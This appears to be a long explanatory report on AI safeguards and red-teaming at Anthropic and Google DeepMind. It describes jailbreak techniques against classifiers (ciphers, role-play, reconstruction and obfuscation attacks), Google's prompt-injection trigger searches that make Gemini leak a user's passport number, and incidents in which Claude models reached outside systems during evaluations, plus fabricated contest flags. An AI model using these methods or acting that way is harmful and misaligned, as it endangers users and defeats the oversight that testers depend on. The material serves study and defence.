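The headline results for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later version, which the bounty participants never attacked. The researchers built it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave it a much longer list of harmless topics, and limited its scope to chemical weapons. They tested it against thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, which is the source of the claim that the system blocks over 95 percent of jailbreaks.

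It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules from the trial, which covered all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly blocked about 1.74 percent of traffic.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people tried, in more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours. Entrants had to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four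 $55,000 in total. Successful entrants used ciphers and role-play, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words such as "water".

Anthropic pointed out that the contest made things easier for attackers because a program told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real poisoner would have to test the recipe. The company had also committed to not changing the classifiers during the week, whereas in normal use it could investigate an account that kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but real attackers also have more than a week and don't report their successes.

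### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a successor in January 2026, began with two ways people had beaten the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the user hides pieces of a forbidden question in something harmless, such as a long computer program, and has Claude put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the answer, so it could miss that the "flavorings" were chemical ingredients.

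These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but this fell to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The researchers found the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

Their first remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It missed fewer attacks but used 50 percent more compute than the older pair of classifiers. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only the most suspicious tenth or so of traffic. This greatly reduced the compute needed. It also meant the small classifier could flag more harmless traffic, because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal.

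The largest saving in computation came from using a linear probe instead of a separate model for most of the screening. As Claude processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma models, where a probe on the largest needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. To keep one odd word from cutting off an answer, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training. They also gave more weight to errors at the tokens with the highest scores, so that training would not penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

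In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers compared this system with the earlier designs, including a rebuilt first-generation system. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

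| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts by red-teamers | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent when the final system guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 classifiers. The paper claims a fortyfold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which was the design that used the most computation. The reduction is about 29-fold when the final system is compared with the rebuilt first generation.

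On the researchers' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent with the rebuilt first-generation system to 0.05 percent with the final one. This is much smaller than the 87 percent drop Anthropic advertises, which starts from 0.38 percent. The researchers measured the final system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real conversations without acting on them. The conference-page summary of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036 percent and a 5.4-fold saving in compute, but those figures are for two classifiers in sequence, before the researchers added the probe.

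The evidence on robustness is promising but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which did not amount to a universal jailbreak. However, a rate calculated from one flaw is very uncertain. If the final system were no better than the first generation, and each attempt had the same independent chance of finding a flaw, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one flaw about 12 percent of the time. The systems tested also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between tests.

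According to a footnote in the paper, red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system may be stronger, but the lack of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme does not show that none exists.

Only four of the original ten team members, Sharma, Wei, Peng and Zhou, are among the successor paper's 29 authors. Fourteen of the 29 get credit for infrastructure, the engineering that makes a filter run on live traffic. By 2026 the classifiers were still a research project, but they had also become a product that needed many engineers.

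### Orr's arrival and Sharma's resignation

Dave Orr came from Google DeepMind to lead Safeguards in 2025. He explained the move in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a forum post he wrote a few weeks after starting. By then, Anthropic had applied stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Orr wrote that his team's classifiers and probes checked every turn of conversation with Opus. He wanted to hire more machine learning experts and did not require safety experience.

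Orr had worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, so his arrival only shifted experience between frontier developers, as did Scandinaro's later move from Anthropic to OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini, a well-known specialist in attacks on machine learning, had also moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic earlier that year.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the job was worth doing. One argued that misuse through Anthropic's own service was a small part of the danger, because malicious users could turn to other companies' models, stolen models, or models with public weights, which he thought were six to twelve months behind the best. He advised most applicants to work on misalignment. Orr replied that good safeguards at one company put pressure on the others, and that Anthropic's work had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another reader asked whether Anthropic would keep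 publishing its safeguards research and was told that it planned to. The paper on the successor system shows that it has done so, at least for its main defence, although the 2025 paper openly left out some details for security reasons.

Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led the research team from its start. NDTV reported that he announced his resignation on February 9, 2026. The paper on the successor system, most of which he had written, had come out about a month earlier.

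Press reports differed slightly on whom he was criticising. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said the safety team faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. In the passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he complained more broadly of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which he said he had seen in himself and within the organisation. That complaint is not evidence that Anthropic had weakened the classifiers.

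It is unclear who succeeded Sharma, or whether his team still existed under the same name by late 2026. Orr's post shows that he led Safeguards in 2025, but not whether he still did a year later.

### What Anthropic advertised for

Anthropic's job postings show in more detail how it divided the work. They are undated, so the dates below are when copies were saved.

By late August 2025, Anthropic had posted a job listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*, for people to study jailbreaks, automated red teaming and monitoring, the same subjects it had given the Safeguards Research Team. It placed the Robustness team under Alignment Science but also counted it as part of the broader safeguards organisation. The two teams may have been the same team under a new name, or two groups that shared people. The job paid $315,000 to $560,000 a year, and Anthropic pointed applicants to five of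 its papers, several of them on new jailbreaks.

Other jobs had more to do with ordinary computer security. In January 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* to attack its products as a criminal would, including through payment fraud and networks of fake accounts. It asked for experience in breaking into web applications and listed adversarial machine learning only as a bonus.

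By May it was also advertising for vulnerability researchers in the job posting *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards*. They would study how criminals might use language models to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and help the owners of flawed software repair it. This is close to the Frontier Red Team's cyber work, although the job was in Safeguards.

A job advert for Safeguards Labs, which a job site had copied by April 2026, describes a team closer to Sharma's old one. Anthropic called Labs a small, new team that would have about three researchers for every software engineer. It would look for new ways to detect misuse and harmful accounts, test them on past data or a small part of live traffic, and hand over what worked to the teams that run the filters. Labs was recruiting two months after Sharma left and may have taken over some of his team's work. But its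 research focused more on finding abusive users, and Anthropic did not describe it as a replacement.

Judging by these notices, Anthropic's safeguards hiring went well beyond robustness research. An academic who had spent years on adversarial examples would have been an obvious candidate for the Robustness job and a plausible one for Labs, but would have struggled to get either security job without experience of breaking into real systems.

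The number of notices is much less informative. A July 2026 report put Anthropic's open safety posts at 32, but the figure remains unconfirmed. A job board shows only current openings, so checking the figure would require a copy of the board from that month and a decision about which jobs count as safety. The Robustness job, for example, belonged to two parts of the company.

### The 150 engineers

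On August 31, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger movement of staff in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Fortune (2026) reported the figure two days later in an article on how Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to incidents with their models. The move was neither a large expansion of the safeguards team nor a response to those incidents.

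The reassignment was temporary and began in early April, well before the July incidents became public. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough that well-funded attackers would want to steal it. Each team had to meet set conditions before its members could return to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Many of the 150 engineers were probably building products again by the time the public read about them.

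They had also been doing a different job. They reduced the number of people and programs with access to the models' weights, blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters, and made internal services prove their identity to one another. These measures protect Anthropic from thieves, and from its own models if they try to get out, but they don't stop a customer from asking Claude for help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates "Security", which covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, from "Safeguards", which covers dangerous use of them.

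Anthropic says that researchers who normally trained models also moved temporarily to safeguards and security in the spring. It does not say how many moved or how they were divided between the two. These researchers and the 150 engineers were all existing employees.

The incidents had little to do with the strength of the safeguards. In the three cases that Anthropic reported in July, it had deliberately left Claude's cyber safeguards off so that an outside tester could measure what the models could do, and a mistake in the tester's setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that its spring effort had overlooked such evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has since built a classifier that monitors for a model's attempts to break out of a test, blocks them before they run and alerts a human. This supports a 2025 argument by one of Orr's readers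 that the best reason to work on safeguards was that the same methods might later help to control misaligned models.

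## Anthropic: the Frontier Red Team

Anthropic uses its Frontier Red Team's tests of new models to help decide how strong a model's safeguards have to be at release. The team had about 15 researchers in 2025 and grew more slowly that year than the rest of the company. Anthropic also tells the team to publicise its findings, which some outside experts think makes its research useful for lobbying and marketing as well as for safety.

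### Who joined, and what they do

Logan Graham helped found the team in 2022 and has led it since November of that year. He had just spent two years advising the British prime minister on AI, research funding and technology security, according to the CV he submitted for a US House of Representatives hearing in December 2025. For his Oxford doctorate in machine learning, he worked on causality and interpretability. He has published little on attacks and defences apart from two papers with many authors: the Constitutional Classifiers paper and a study of deceptive models that stayed deceptive through safety training.

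The people Graham recruited had similarly mixed backgrounds. Goldman reported that they included a bioengineering expert and three physicists, and Graham told her that he most wanted "craftiness". Keane Lucas, who works on cyber operations, is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. A robustness specialist could do well on the team, but the team mainly measures what models can do rather than testing defences.

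In early 2025 the team had small groups for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to a recruiting post by one of its members, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025). Each group began with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause a catastrophe in the group's field and what abilities the model would need. The researchers then designed tests for those abilities, ran them on current models and tried to predict when later models would pass. They also built safe demonstrations of dangerous abilities to show officials and other experts.

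Other staff built the sealed-off computer environments where the tests run, and the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Poor software can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may fail at a task it could do with better tools. Heaton wrote that engineers in the job spent half their time thinking about questions such as how much text a model would have to produce to build a computing cluster and copy itself onto it.

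### Eleven people, then fifteen

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the team had grown to 11 people, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Goldman's figure of about 15 came nine months later. Graham's CV also lists 15 researchers, plus dozens of outside contractors. The two figures agree, but both may have come from Graham, one of the people Goldman interviewed.

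Anthropic as a whole grew much faster, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports these figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. It also puts growth over the year to September 2026 at about 170 percent, which implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025 (5,300 ÷ 2.7).

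Between the two counts, the team grew by a little over a third while the company roughly doubled, so the team's share of all staff fell from about 1.2 percent to about 0.8 percent. The team would have needed 23 people to keep its share, so an error of two or three in either count would not change the result. A team that writes automated tests does not have to grow as fast as the sales force, and the contractors may have taken on some of the extra work. Still, these figures do not support the idea that Anthropic was putting a rising share of its staff into this kind of testing.

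In March 2026 Anthropic made the team part of a new body, the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the Institute's size at around 30 people. According to Anthropic, the Institute also took in Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic gave no breakdown by team, so the total doesn't show how large the red team was or whether it had grown. The Institute's three named founding hires were for work on the rule of law and economics.

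### From a test result to a release

The Frontier Red Team's tests affect a model's release through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities to determine when a model needs stricter protection. The team runs thousands of tests to find out how close a new model is to these thresholds, and the results can lead the company to tighten its safeguards, its internal security or both.

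In February 2025, the team's results led Anthropic to delay the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. Five team members were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they learned that a controlled trial suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Trials of this kind compare how people perform with and without a model's help. The five studied the results in their hotel room for hours but still could not tell whether the model was safe. This account comes from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which took it from a TIME cover story. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth, one of the story's reporters, writes that he spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters and that he and his colleagues drew on nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers, so TIME probably got the account from the company.

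The episode shows that a worrying result could stop a launch, but the result arrived only days before the planned launch, and the people best placed to interpret it could not do so with confidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said he does not think anyone has a method of "safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems". Anthropic evidently satisfied itself in the end. In March the team summarised a year of tests on four model releases in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The team reported "early warning" signs, with models near or above undergraduate level in cybersecurity and at expert level in some areas of biology, but judged that current models still fell short of its thresholds for a substantially higher risk to national security.

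Two months after that post, the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its first use of that level. The level is meant for models that would help someone obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly more than a search engine would. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and added filters to block answers that would help with such weapons. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and did not say that Opus 4 had definitely reached the threshold for the level.

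In February, when Anthropic had doubts about a model, it held the model back for ten days and then released it without these protections. By May, it could release a model it had doubts about with classifiers in place. The research on filters probably made it easier for the company to act on the red team's warnings, because doing so no longer required a long delay.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the team, told Goldman that nobody could game its hardest cyber tests because the company had never published them. That is a good reason for secrecy, since a model that has seen a test in its training data may pass without having the skill, but readers then have to trust Anthropic's account of the scores. Clark based his forecast of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" on those scores. He acknowledged the general problem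 a year later in an NPR interview, reported in WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026): "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying." He also said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but not what it had slowed, when or for how long.

The policy behind the tests has since become less strict. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. The change came in the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The team can still find that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic's managers now have more freedom to decide how to respond.

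### A red team in the policy division

When Goldman's article appeared in September 2025, the team belonged to Anthropic's policy division, led by Clark. He called the placement a "very intentional decision" and wanted the team to produce evidence to guide public debate as well as the company's own choices. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including Safeguards, reported to its technical leaders, and the comparable groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were organisationally closer to research and security. Heaton had described the Frontier Red Team that February as embedded in both the policy and research organisations, so it was not fully separate from Anthropic's technical side.

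The team's job therefore included publicizing the risks it found. Graham said he knew of no other team with explicit orders to find these risks as fast as possible and tell the world about them. In August 2025 the team launched a blog called Red, which Anthropic describes as a place for informal updates on what its models mean for national security, written for policymakers, civil society and other researchers. The same month, Lucas gave the team's first talk at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas.

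Much of what the team published that year was about Claude's abilities, and some of it was unflattering. Lucas described how Claude had beaten many human entrants in hacking contests, where competitors prove they have broken in by stealing secret codes called flags. He also said that it made up fake flags and, when overwhelmed, began musing about the philosophy of security. According to the blog, Claude often placed in the top quarter of these contests but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems. Other posts covered a month in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and an experiment testing how much it helped staff work with a robot dog.

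### Whose interests the research serves

Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said that putting the team under policy probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington, and "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staff member, made a similar point more approvingly, saying that companies that build their products around safety and transparency help write the rules and earn the trust that wins sensitive government work.

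The main worry is that a team reporting to a policy division could feel pressure over which results to publish first and how to describe them, even if it runs every test honestly. A policy division's job is to persuade governments, and frightening results help it do so by showing that the company takes danger seriously and by supporting the rules it favours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to get regulations that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the catastrophic risks themselves were overblown. Other critics complained that Anthropic did too little, and the non-profits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute gave it and other leading companies poor marks for managing risk.

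Clark said he expected the work to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems", but that its main purpose was to learn about safety, and that publishing would encourage others to work on the same risks. Graham said that the public needs to know what the models can do, and that the team had worked out which information was too sensitive to share. These replies give reasons to publish but don't address Weedon's point about incentives, because a team with excellent reasons to publish can still report to someone with an interest in what it says.

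Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed judging Anthropic by whether it would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He thought nobody could yet know. The ten-day delay counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, though ten days is a small sacrifice. Amodei has since offered larger examples, including the delay of the company's Mythos model and what thezvi calls "crazy aggressive" filtering of biology questions. The blogger accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them for other reasons.

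The July 2026 incidents are a better test of the team's candour, because the news was bad for Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber evaluations and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It published the findings under the Frontier Red Team's name in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and urged other developers to make the same search. But Anthropic also sent Congress a letter saying that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. According to thezvi, it later walked the letter back. The letter put the most comfortable interpretation on the damaging facts that Anthropic's researchers disclosed. This is roughly the conflict one would expect from Weedon's argument, although it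 arose outside the red team's own report.

By then Anthropic had changed the structure that Weedon criticised. When it created the Institute, it also made Public Policy a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, responsible for the company's positions on issues such as export controls and transparency rules. Clark gave up policy to become head of public benefit and took the red team with him. He still led the Institute in November, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

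The change separates the researchers somewhat from the lobbyists, but the team is still involved in politics. In July, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Graham was calling for common standards across the industry and warning that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves. He was speaking as head of the team, whose tests provided some of the evidence for his position.

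### The turn to cyber research

The team's work shifted heavily towards computer security in 2026. In a job advertisement that year, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic said the team was concentrating on highly autonomous and self-improving systems, especially those with "cyberphysical capabilities". The company expected models to reach expert or even superhuman level in several areas of cybersecurity within the year. It still placed the team in its Policy organisation and called it "small" and "focused".

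Anthropic said that, besides measuring danger, new recruits would build tools that let a model find and repair software flaws by itself, stage contests between AI attackers and AI defenders on a simulated network, and turn their findings into demonstrations for policymakers. As earlier work, it cited a partnership with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and research on zero-days, flaws that a program's owner does not yet know about. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $850,000 a year, compared with a maximum of $560,000 for its Robustness job. It asked for deep expertise in security but did not mention adversarial machine learning.

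The team also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving deeper into a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

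That rise may partly reflect how Anthropic chose the cases. It included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment, and its investigators may have become better at spotting serious attackers during the year. A second finding, which depends less on the trend, is that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Defenders can therefore no longer judge an attacker's skill well by counting techniques.

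Some of the team's projects were defensive. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, using Claude made this much faster, which could help plant operators find weak points before attackers do.

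The largest defensive effort was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in software. Revell's article links the project's launch to the discovery that models could now hack devices and steal money, and Graham explained this to the public. The team later drew on the experience to build OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs for flaws at their maintainers' request. The team's web page, *Frontier Red Team*, presents the scanner alongside a project in which Claude helped to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. It is unclear how much of Glasswing's searching the team did itself. A group of its size would have needed help, and Anthropic's advertisement describes its cyber researchers as working with the Security, Safeguards and Policy teams.

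Anthropic's descriptions of the team have come to give biology less prominence. In 2025 the Red blog listed its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. By November 2026 the team's page listed cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The team may now count its biological tests under national security, or another group at Anthropic may have taken them over.

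## Google DeepMind: security research under stricter publication review

Google already employed some of the best-known robustness researchers before 2023, so the conditions they worked under matter more here than hiring. The company merged its two AI laboratories and turned much of their effort towards Gemini, its family of large language models. Staff then told the Financial Times that publishing had become harder. Seven weeks after that report, Google DeepMind's security researchers published a paper showing how often they could still get the newest Gemini model to leak a user's private data.

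### One laboratory instead of two

Ian Goodfellow and two Google colleagues wrote one of the field's founding papers, *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples* (2015). In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, and eight co-authors, including Goodfellow and Aleksander Madry, published a guide to testing defences against such examples. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, also had a reputation for open research.

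Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the Financial Times story, traces the change in publication policy to this merger. It adds that Gemini product teams now had better access to resources than research teams. A former engineer told Nolan (2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*) that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products.

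None of these accounts covers security researchers separately. These researchers may have gained more from the change than most of their colleagues, because they now had a widely used product to attack and a chance to change how the company trained it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that they had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and that the company added their attack data to Gemini's training. But any flaw they found was now in one of Google's most important products, so managers had a commercial reason to care whether it was published.

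### Who tests and defends Gemini

Google DeepMind's Security & Privacy Research Team produced the paper and announced it in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). Other specialists test Gemini by attacking it inside Workspace, Google's package of email, calendar and document programs. Google says in a post about Workspace that it looks for new attacks through internal and external programmes. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments across Google DeepMind. Outside organisations also test the models, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Google DeepMind, 2025).

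Google does not appear to have published a headcount for any of these groups. The Gemini paper has 14 authors, all listed under Google DeepMind, but that number is a poor guide to team size. One author managed the programme, a few mainly gave guidance or helped with the writing, and the acknowledgements name five past contributors and advisers.

The available staff figures cover research and engineering as a whole. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers through public information, told Nolan that Google DeepMind's staff in these roles had grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, which both started from a much smaller base. In the second quarter of 2023 the division hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. A quarter of those who left in the year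 to August 2026 went to Anthropic, the most common destination. Carlini and Dave Orr had gone there in 2025. Zeki's published figures do not show how many of the others who left worked on security.

### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times published its story on April 1, 2025. Seven current and former research scientists told the paper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and the company could hold some papers for six months, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports. The embargo applied to generative AI papers that the company considered strategic.

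The company stopped other papers altogether. According to ITdaily, these were papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. The company could also hold back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It reportedly blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

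DeepMind disputed that it suppresses such work, saying that it publishes security flaws under a responsible disclosure policy, according to a Financial Times report cited by Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*. The company also said that it remained committed to publishing research and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

An earlier case supports the reply. In 2023 a team led by DeepMind researchers extracted several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28, after OpenAI had issued a patch, as SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* reports. The finding was embarrassing for Google's main competitor. But this happened more than a year before the Financial Times story, so the company could have published that paper and blocked a later one. The blocked paper is not public, so outsiders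 cannot tell whether it described a flaw that OpenAI had failed to fix or whether the reviewers objected for another reason.

Responsible disclosure and an embargo can both delay a paper by months. Disclosure protects the users of a flawed system, and the paper can be published once the owner has fixed the flaw. An embargo on strategic papers protects the company's lead over its competitors, so fixing the flaw does not shorten it. Because developers replace their models several times a year, a paper held for six months may describe an attack on a model that few people still use.

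The rules also affect careers, because academics judge researchers largely by their publications. One person told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily says that some scientists left over it. Zeki's analysts think the rules may have made the division less attractive to research-minded staff. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay, the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, and low morale. The publication rules probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of pay and shares. Carlini wrote in *Career update* that people at Anthropic shared his views on publishing security research.

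### How the researchers attacked Gemini

The Gemini paper is the best available test of the Financial Times story, since it is about security, concerns Google's own product and appeared shortly afterwards. It studies a prompt injection attack in which a user asks Gemini to summarise his last email. The email contains a "trigger", text that an attacker has written to make Gemini send out private information from the same conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls its email function with the attacker's address and the right number. A program can check this exactly, so the study does not rely on the unreliable judges that make jailbreak results hard to compare.

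The attacker does not know the passport number or what the user has said to Gemini. He therefore needs one trigger that works in as many conversations as possible. In simplified form, Shi and colleagues searched for the trigger *x* with the highest value of

*S*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *A*(*M*(*u*_*i*, *d*_*i*, *x*), *d*_*i*)

Here *u*_*i* is the user's side of conversation *i*, *d*_*i* is the private information in it, and *M* is Gemini's output after it reads *u*_*i*, *d*_*i* and the trigger. *A* equals 1 if that output sends *d*_*i* to the attacker and 0 otherwise, so *S* is the share of the *N* conversations in which the theft works. The researchers used invented conversations, 2,000 for each scenario, and held some back to test the finished triggers.

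Google DeepMind's researchers automated the search for triggers in three main ways. One, Beam Search, starts with a blunt request for the data, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to obey. In another, the Actor-Critic attack, one language model proposes triggers and a second suggests improvements. Both methods use the probabilities Gemini assigns to possible outputs, which an outsider may have to estimate.

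The third method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only Gemini's visible output. This makes the search harder, because each attempted theft either works or fails, and the failures don't show which trigger came closest. The researchers solved this by scoring each trigger by edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the function call they wanted. A trigger that made Gemini call the email function but leave out the passport number scored better than one that had no effect.

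Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, TAP succeeded close to 100 percent of the time in nearly every scenario, and a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to make. TAP was the cheapest attack and generally the most effective, and an outsider could also have run it.

### Eight defences, then more training

The researchers next added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Some changed the prompt, such as by marking off the untrusted text or having another model paraphrase it. Others were meant to detect attacks, including one that measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Perplexity is very high for the random tokens that Beam Search produces, but the detector was little help against the other two attack methods, whose triggers read like ordinary language.

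For each defence, the team compared triggers built against the undefended model with adaptive triggers, which were built against the defence itself. The adaptive triggers did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other eight, probably because feedback from a defended model can mislead the search for triggers, so that it misses remaining weaknesses. Developers therefore need to try both kinds of attack before calling a defence strong.

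The best defence, and one of the simplest, was to warn Gemini, after it had read the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. In a scenario where the attacker used a calendar invitation, this cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 percent.

The team also tried to make the model itself more resistant. They had a language model write thousands of new triggers based on successful ones, then collected safe answers, mostly by giving Gemini the warning and keeping the cases in which it ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so that the team could test whether the resistance carried over to a new tool.

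The results for passport numbers, with no outside defences, were as follows.

| Tool and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

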